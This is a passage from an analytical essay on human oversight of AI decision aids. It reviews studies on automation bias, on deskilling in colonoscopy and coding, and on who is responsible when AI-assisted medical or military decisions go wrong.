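In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared this remedy with two others. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three obstacles had similar effects, so the table combines them.

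| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people were still much less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also made less use of the AI's right advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to 67 per cent.

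When errors are rare, a 30-second wait also takes a lot of time for each error it prevents. Over 1,000 cases, the waits add up to 500 minutes. If the machine makes 10 errors and the wait lowers the share that people follow from 64 to 48 per cent, it prevents 1.6 errors, which is more than five hours of waiting for each. Some of that time is useful if people study the case while they wait, but a hospital might do better to use those hours for second readings of selected scans.

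Users' opinions are a poor guide to which design is safest. Participants who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The experiment included no experts, so it can't show how much a pause would help a radiologist.

### Explanations

Explanations can make a machine's wrong answers more convincing, even though they are meant to help people spot and reject bad reasoning. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

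The net effect is a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44 per cent of the time. Another version of Khanna and colleagues' paper gives the effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would reduce the gain to about 1.9 points and raise the threshold to 52 per cent. Explanations can therefore be worth having even though they mislead people in some cases.

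However, explanations help overconfident novices most. These students gained 9.9 points overall, while those who knew the material and were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. A hospital that adds explanations for everyone may therefore make the staff best able to catch the software's errors less likely to do so.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 111 medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none while the students answered 25 exam-style questions. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed the loss of accuracy. The commentary *Reconciling how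 clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that the students had not yet begun clinical training.

Practising clinicians resisted wrong AI advice better than laypeople in a 2026 study of skin diseases. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a persuasive explanation accompanied bad advice, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Digital Health Insights reports that a wrong AI answer lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 per cent on its own and by 21.1 per cent when a language model explained it. When the AI was right, explanations improved accuracy by 13.4 per cent. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

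This seems to conflict with the results for mammograms, where wrong ratings misled even very experienced readers. One possible reason is that Dratsch and colleagues first built up the readers' trust with 10 right answers. Another is that neighbouring points on a rating scale are easier to confuse than two different diseases. Neither study can show which matters more, or whether the staff of a particular hospital would resist a wrong explanation.

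### Displayed uncertainty and warnings

Showing people when software is unsure takes almost no time, and could in principle let them save their scrutiny for those cases. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Experts may fare no better, since uncertain predictions did harm in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists.

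Information about how well developers have tested a system may have more influence, at least on some people. West Point cadets switched answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the decision aid had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate either way. In that experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not improve anyone's accuracy. In real use, such information should improve accuracy if the testing was actually done.

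General warnings seem less effective. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a randomised trial in which students changed their diagnosis after AI advice 15.9 per cent of the time with a warning and 15.3 per cent without it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Both groups gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, so a warning that made them even more cautious might have made their diagnoses less accurate.

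Asking doctors to think about their trust in an AI hasn't clearly helped either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a step meant to correct doctors' trust did not improve their diagnoses. Those who took the step overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30 per cent, and the procedure gave them no feedback on this error. Doctors need evidence of how often a system is right to correct their trust in it.

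### Planted errors and workload limits

One way to supply that evidence is to deliberately show staff the machine's mistakes. *Do as AI say* suggests that new users work through a library of selected cases that reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses, and calls the details an open research question. A hospital could go further and add cases with known machine errors to the daily workload. If the software makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the hospital adds 40 such cases, a radiologist would see an error about once in 21 cases instead of once in 100.

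Planting errors would also let the hospital measure r directly, because it knows the right answers. With 40 planted cases and a catch rate of 30 per cent, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small decline. The hospital would need 40 extra readings and a reliable way to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone's treatment.

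Planted errors could also cause under-reliance. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reviews research in which trust in automated systems fell quickly after an error and was hard to restore. Staff would need to know that the errors were planted and how often the software is wrong on its own. The gain from planted errors in AI-assisted diagnosis or targeting is unknown, so a hospital that tries them should start with a randomly chosen half of its staff.

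The evidence for workload limits is also indirect. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, which could have shorter time limits or hide parts of the aircraft. Pressure may have increased their reliance on the advice, but relying on it may be the right response when part of the aircraft is hidden. The harder rounds also always came last, so the order may have affected the result.

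A limit on cases per hour would at least leave time for checking, but it would require more staff or longer waits. To test whether it improves decisions, an employer would have to vary the workload of experienced staff and count how often they follow wrong advice and how often they ignore correct advice.

### Much more accurate models

Experimenters include many AI errors because they would otherwise learn too little. If a system were wrong once in 100 cases, each participant would have to read 3,000 cases to meet 30 errors. The AI was wrong in 30 per cent of cases in Dratsch and colleagues' main test and in roughly a quarter of cases in the studies by Buçinca and by Khanna. Disease is often over-represented too. Half the mammograms used in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) showed cancer, while screening in the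 MASAI trial found about six cancers per 1,000 women.

The percentages from these experiments therefore can't be carried over to a very accurate model. Dratsch's readers might resist even fewer wrong suggestions if they had seen 1,000 right ones instead of 10. A very accurate model's errors may also be harder to spot. But they would be much rarer, so even if over-reliance became a more common habit, it could harm fewer patients.

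Under-reliance becomes the larger problem once the machine is clearly better than the person. Suppose a doctor alone would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and the machine on 20, with independent errors. Only the doctor is wrong on 98 cases, only the machine on 18, and both on 2. At the rates from the four clinical studies, she would switch to the machine's right answer in 33% of the cases where only she is wrong (s = 0.33) and keep her own right answer in 86% of the cases where only the machine is wrong (r = 0.86). About 70 errors would remain, about 65 of them from keeping her own wrong answer and only 2 or 3 from giving up a right one. Perfect resistance to wrong advice would prevent those 2 or 3 errors, while doubling s would prevent more than 30.

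The same failure can kill people in war. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

AI accuracy can also improve faster than anyone can retrain staff. The Decoder describes a radiology test on which radiologists scored 83 per cent and the best AI model at first scored about 30. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken radiologists still in training. Many of the weaker models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence, so users could not have relied on that stated confidence to decide when to check. A doctor who had learned to distrust the first models would have needed to reconsider within a few months, using current figures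 on the new model's accuracy.

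## Loss of skill among those who supervise

In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were less swayed by wrong suggestions than junior colleagues, presumably because they had read so many scans themselves. If software takes over much of that reading, today's experts may lose some of their skill, and the next generation may never acquire it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem long before modern AI, in factories and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues roughly as follows:

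1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which tend to be the easy ones.
2. The operator keeps whatever is left, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
3. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal running.
4. Skills fade without use. People lose their fine timing, and they struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need.
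5. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with the least practice.

A practised operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has spent years watching a screen may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or his own mistake. Classroom teaching doesn't solve this, because people forget what they never apply. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

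The argument applies to some hybrid systems better than others. An officer who approves Maven's plans for months and then has to draft one during an outage is in the position of Bainbridge's operator. A radiologist who reads only the scans that software flags as difficult gets plenty of practice on hard cases, though she may lose her sense of what an ordinary scan looks like.

### Deskilling and never-skilling

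Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had, and never-skilling is the failure to acquire one. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". They explain that trainees become experts by working through harder and harder cases, and that software that always supplies the answer could take away some of that work.

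Never-skilling is harder to detect because the trainee has no earlier period of full skill to compare with. In a hypothetical example, a trainee starts out finding polyps in 20 per cent of patients and, after two years of working with AI, finds them in 28 per cent when it is switched off. Had she trained without AI, she would have reached 32 per cent. Her record shows only improvement. To detect the shortfall, a hospital would have to compare her with similar trainees who learned without AI, and there will be fewer of those each year.

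Evidence on either problem was scarce until recently. Natali and colleagues searched three databases for articles on AI and deskilling in medicine and included 22 in their review. These were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, so none measured doctors' skill before and after they used AI.

### A fall in detection in Poland

Loss of skill can be measured in colonoscopy by counting how often doctors find an adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The comparison covers 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after, when it was on for some days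 and off for others.

The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed in those months could have done so. A better estimate would subtract the change at similar centres that had no AI:

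effect of AI = (after − before, centres with AI) − (after − before, centres without AI).

If detection had also dropped by 4 points at centres without AI, only 2 of the 6 points would be left to explain. The Polish study had no such centres for comparison. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for this because they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

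Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the busier schedule may have tired the doctors. That is possible, but the suspension also relieved them of screening examinations, so their total workload may have grown much less. His other doubt, that three months is a short time for someone with 27 years of experience to lose a skill, seems stronger. The doctors may only have changed their habits. They had also used the software very little. The study counts 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre.

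Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. If they had become less careful only on days without AI, its help should have raised the rate on the other days above 28.4 per cent. So either they searched less carefully on all days, or the patients had changed, or the software added little. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

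### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that they estimated to be 5 mm or larger.

| | Poland | Norway |
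|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations | 1,443 without AI | 5,013, of which 3,274 without AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | Before they had it and after its removal |
| Detection without AI, before | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection without AI, after | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

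The odds ratio is the odds of finding something after exposure to AI divided by the odds before, so 1 means no change. Both figures are adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients.

The Norwegian estimate is more precise, and its interval excludes an overall fall of more than about 4 percentage points. But the fairest comparison with Poland is the six experienced doctors, whose detection rate fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent. Their interval (0.76 to 1.12) still includes a fall of about 5 points, so a true drop of 2 to 5 points would fit both studies.

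The studies also differed in how long doctors had been without AI when they were tested. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. Among the experienced Norwegians, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI, which left time to recover old habits. The Polish design is therefore more relevant to a hospital worried about a sudden outage, which would happen while staff were still used to the software.

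The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention and so had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between doctors, their final rate was about the same as their first. This does not rule out never-skilling, because the average gap between their first and last phases was 17 months, in which trainees would normally be expected to learn something. Nobody followed similar trainees who never had AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

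Other studies give some reason for optimism. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

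### Software engineers learning a new tool

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from other changes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software engineers wrote two short programs with Trio, a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that engineers who used AI on a coding task scored 50 per cent on average on a test, while those who worked without it scored 67 per cent. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and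 had to fix them, which probably taught them that skill.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
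| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, close to the group without AI. Nobody assigned them to these rows, so their scores do not show that engineers can avoid the loss by asking better questions. Stronger or more curious engineers may ask better questions and also score higher on quizzes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise notes that random assignment establishes the average effect of the AI, but that the comparison between styles of use is only descriptive.

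Anthropic, which makes AI coding tools and whose researchers ran the trial, describes the participants as mostly junior. But more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result concerns people new to a tool, whether or not they are new to the profession. Participants took the quiz right after an exercise of at most 35 minutes, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last.

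For clinicians, the trial supports the idea behind never-skilling, but junior doctors learn over years, with supervisors and thousands of cases, and polyp software only marks possible polyps while the doctor does the examination. The trial is also weak evidence about experts losing a skill they already have. Officers may be worse off than the engineers, because a badly chosen target may not be obvious at once, as a failed program is. The result probably applies best to researchers, many of whom write code with AI, but even for them the trial tested understanding of a tool, not the ability to judge a scientific result.

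### Skills that may safely be lost

Some surgeons think the worry is exaggerated. In Tanner's report on a health conference, Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalls fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole (laparoscopic) and robotic surgery might not be able to deal with complications, because they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology has advanced enough that surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

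He is right that a profession needn't preserve every old skill. But a keyhole surgeon still performs the operation, using a new skill in place of the old one. A doctor who accepts software's answers may gain no new skill that helps her notice when they are wrong. Chehade's younger colleagues presumably also had older surgeons nearby who could still operate the old way.

Losing a skill does little harm as long as the person supervising the machine can still catch its errors, and she or someone else can do the work when the machine is unavailable. Few mathematicians need to do long division quickly, because they can spot an absurd answer and can wait if the calculator stops working.

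How much the second condition matters depends on how often the machine is off. Let u be the share of examinations done without AI, g the gain in detection when it is on, and d the loss when it is off. Patients as a group are better off with AI if

(1 − u) × g > u × d.

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain is real and deskilling caused the whole 6-point fall in Poland, AI would still raise detection overall unless it was off for more than 57 per cent of examinations. But they suspect that some of the gain in those trials came from doctors doing worse than usual on the examinations without AI. In their own centres, detection with AI was lower than it had been before AI was introduced, which would make the gain negative. The argument for accepting some loss of skill therefore depends on measuring the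 gain against doctors who have not been using AI.

The skills that supervisors need to keep also differ between fields. A mathematician can usually wait for an AI service to come back, so she mainly needs to be able to find a false step. An army can't assume that its software will be available, because an enemy has good reason to attack it. The ban on Anthropic's products, announced the day before the Iran war, shows that a dispute with a supplier can also threaten access.

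### What might protect skill

Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

The Polish centres were already doing something similar, since their doctors worked without AI in nearly half of the later examinations. If the decline was real, that much practice did not prevent it. Neither colonoscopy study compared different amounts of practice, so neither shows how much is enough. If AI really adds 8 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, switching it off for practice on 100 patients means missing adenomas in about eight more of them. Radiologists can avoid such misses by practising on old scans, or by reading each new scan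 before they see the software's marks.

Testing staff without AI could at least reveal a loss of skill, but one doctor's detection rates on ordinary patients vary too much to show it reliably. To detect a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in a single doctor, a hospital would need roughly 800 examinations before and 800 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 each in each period. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers would give a result much sooner, provided the cases were new to the doctor each time.

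Trainees could also get access in stages, learning to do the task alone before using AI. Randomised trials outside medicine give clearer evidence that AI help can reduce learning than that staged access would prevent this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school pupils, in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice by 48 per cent but lowered scores in a later exam without it by 17 per cent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a trial that varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles. Participants' scores improved by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 when the cost was high and 1.32 when it was low. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the evidence was weak even for the largest difference, between no AI and low-cost help (p < 0.10, one-sided).

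Another option is to have the trainee do the work and the AI comment on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a trial with 968 participants who practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. A hospital could try the same with trainees reading old scans, though a trial of conversation practice is weak evidence that it would work for scans.

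The Air Force's DASH experiments compared planners and software in short exercises, so they can't show whether officers lose skill as they use such tools. The progress measures in Hegseth's strategy, such as usage and cycle times, wouldn't show this either. A headquarters could find out by having staff plan from old files without Maven every few months and giving a randomly chosen group extra unaided practice in between. The same exercise would show whether staff could keep working if the system went down.

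## Who answers when a shared decision goes wrong

A supervisor who can no longer catch a machine's errors may still have to answer for them. It is fair to blame her for a harm only if she had control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, the facts that mattered.

Sharing a decision with software can leave the person who makes it with less control and less knowledge. Suppose software tags a mammogram "normal", a radiologist clears it in half a minute, and the patient turns out to have cancer. The radiologist made the final decision, but the tag may have made her look less carefully, and she may not know which tumours the software tends to miss. The company that made the software may know this from its tests, but it has never seen this patient and can't stop the decision. A manager decided how many scans the radiologist had to read in an hour. Each had some control and some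 knowledge, but perhaps nobody had enough of both to answer for the error.

Answering for a harm can also mean more than taking the blame. The hospital may owe the woman an explanation and compensation even if none of its staff were to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines upset the usual division of responsibility between maker and user. An operating manual describes how a machine will behave, which gives its user control over it. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes its own rules, so neither maker nor user can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither has enough control to deserve blame.

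One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. That was sensible, but a false alarm can still cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. A human expert could check each diagnosis, but the program is meant for places that have no such expert.

The argument is weaker for most clinical software, which stays the same between updates. Its maker can measure how often it fails, even without knowing which patient will be affected. The company that sells the software and the hospital that buys it both accept a known risk, and they can answer for that choice. Matthias himself allows that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He also notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that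 are nobody's fault.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat the enemy like vermin, and grieving relatives can't learn who decided to kill and why. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its designers built it to choose for itself, the officer who launched it couldn't predict the attack, and punishing a machine makes little sense. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

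Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that somebody must answer, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This would give victims' relatives someone to question and a general a strong reason to find out how a weapon behaves before accepting responsibility for it. But punishing her for an attack she neither caused nor could have foreseen would still seem unfair.

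*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as resting on an incoherent assumption. One version of this objection is that if the machine really decides, we should be able to blame it. Otherwise, its behaviour results from choices by the people who designed, bought and launched it, and they remain answerable. That seems right for present systems, although the responsibility may be spread so widely that each person's share is small.

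Sparrow also accepted that requiring human approval would avoid the problem he raised in the short to medium term, though he expected the pace of battle to push people out of the decision. With Maven, an officer still gives the order, so there is always someone to blame, but it is harder to tell whether that officer had enough control and knowledge to deserve it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when a system she barely controlled fails. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation.

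Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A blocked filter had started the accident, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with it. Yet two weeks later a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

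Certification rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after its autopilot handed control to a crew with little practice at flying by hand. Under the rules, only the pilots could have failed, because the rules don't cover a failure in the handover itself.

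In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may have deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

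Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the public heard of the overdoses nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. She suggests that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system. Her cases illustrate this well, but they can't show how often it happens.

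### When oversight rules protect the system

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He also found that the policies therefore make faulty software seem acceptable, because somebody is supposedly watching it, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability when it causes harm. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a face-recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work.

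Green later gave a simple reason why oversight fails. He said that staff who review decisions by Google's spam filter are on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. Under such a rule, a hospital would have to show that its radiologists catch the software's errors when working at their usual speed.

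His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. In the PRAIM study, for example, alerts led radiologists to reconsider scans and find cancers. But because oversight works better in some systems than others, there is good reason to demand evidence for each one. Public approval would be slow and hard to combine with military secrecy, but a hospital or army could require the evidence without it.

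### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information, options or time to change the outcome.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Let P be the statement "children are present at the target". A method for checking P tracks it if

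- the method would report P if P were true, and
- the method would not report P if P were false.

These conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record isn't enough to meet them. One classifier distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies by whether there was snow in them. It did well on its test photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The system must also act on what it detects. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, detecting children has to change the plan.

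Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then no one person meets both requirements, and there is a responsibility gap.

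A person's responsibility can also begin before the harmful event. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let her do her job, and the makers should design them so that she can.

A decision can meet the test for meaningful control and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control, which is why she is guilty. The test also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be or whose reasons count, so two people could apply it to the same system and disagree.

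### Medicine: a cancer tagged "normal"

In the mammogram example, tracking depends on what the radiologist does with the tag. If she reads the scan as carefully as she would without it, she can still find a cancer that the software missed. If the tag makes her skim, she will call the scan normal whether or not the patient has cancer. Tracing requires that someone, perhaps the head of the screening service, knows how often this happens and accepts responsibility for it.

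A clinician owes her patient a duty of care, and courts generally ask what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. Whether she followed or ignored software does not by itself settle whether she was negligent, though jurors may treat the two differently. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if AI had detected it, 56 per cent if the radiologist had used no AI, and 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too.

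The participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate as a jury would. But if real jurors react the same way, radiologists have a reason to follow AI alerts even when they disagree. In PRAIM, radiologists stood by their judgement after about half of the alerts. If a hospital records each dismissed alert, a patient's lawyer may later use that record, so a cautious radiologist could protect herself by recalling more healthy women.

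American regulation relies on clinicians in another way. It exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so mammogram software stays regulated. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This makes sense if clinicians review the reasons, but if they don't have time, the rule has the flaw that Green describes.

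Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Awareness of automation bias may not help much on its own, since general warnings have had little measurable effect on how people use AI advice.

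New EU product liability rules, which cover software, including AI, make it easier to claim against the maker. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, because even good screening software misses some. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Member states must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and they apply only to products put on the market after that date.

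### Defence: the Minab school

The targeting process that led to the strike on the school in Minab fails the tracking condition, because it gave the school the same label it would have given a military base. It is also doubtful that the process meets the tracing condition, since the analyst who had noticed changes at the site apparently had no part in the strike, and some Central Command staff reportedly overestimated Maven. This is close to the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which some people have the knowledge and others have the responsibility.

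Someone may still be to blame. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Commercial satellite images of the school were available, so the people who approved the strike could have known it was a school, even if they did not. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

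A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". This excludes the software but doesn't establish which person should answer. If that person were a junior officer with a minute to click through each target, she would be in a moral crumple zone. Senior commanders have more control over staffing and pace, and according to the War on the Rocks article, a mistake puts their careers and possibly their liberty at risk.

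Punishing an individual for a war crime is difficult because the crime generally requires intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An honest mistake is usually not enough. Commanders can also be liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule is little help if no subordinate committed a crime.

A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, whether or not any individual is guilty. Victims can seldom enforce this duty in court. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American courts dismissed a suit that victims' relatives had brought against the government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

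Rules on software fill little of this gap. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. Palantir's contracts reportedly leave responsibility for data quality to the government. As with certified autopilots, the product can meet its specification while the combination of software, data and staff fails. Dividing responsibility this way is reasonable if the buyer has people who check the data, but the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who might have noticed civilians at a site.

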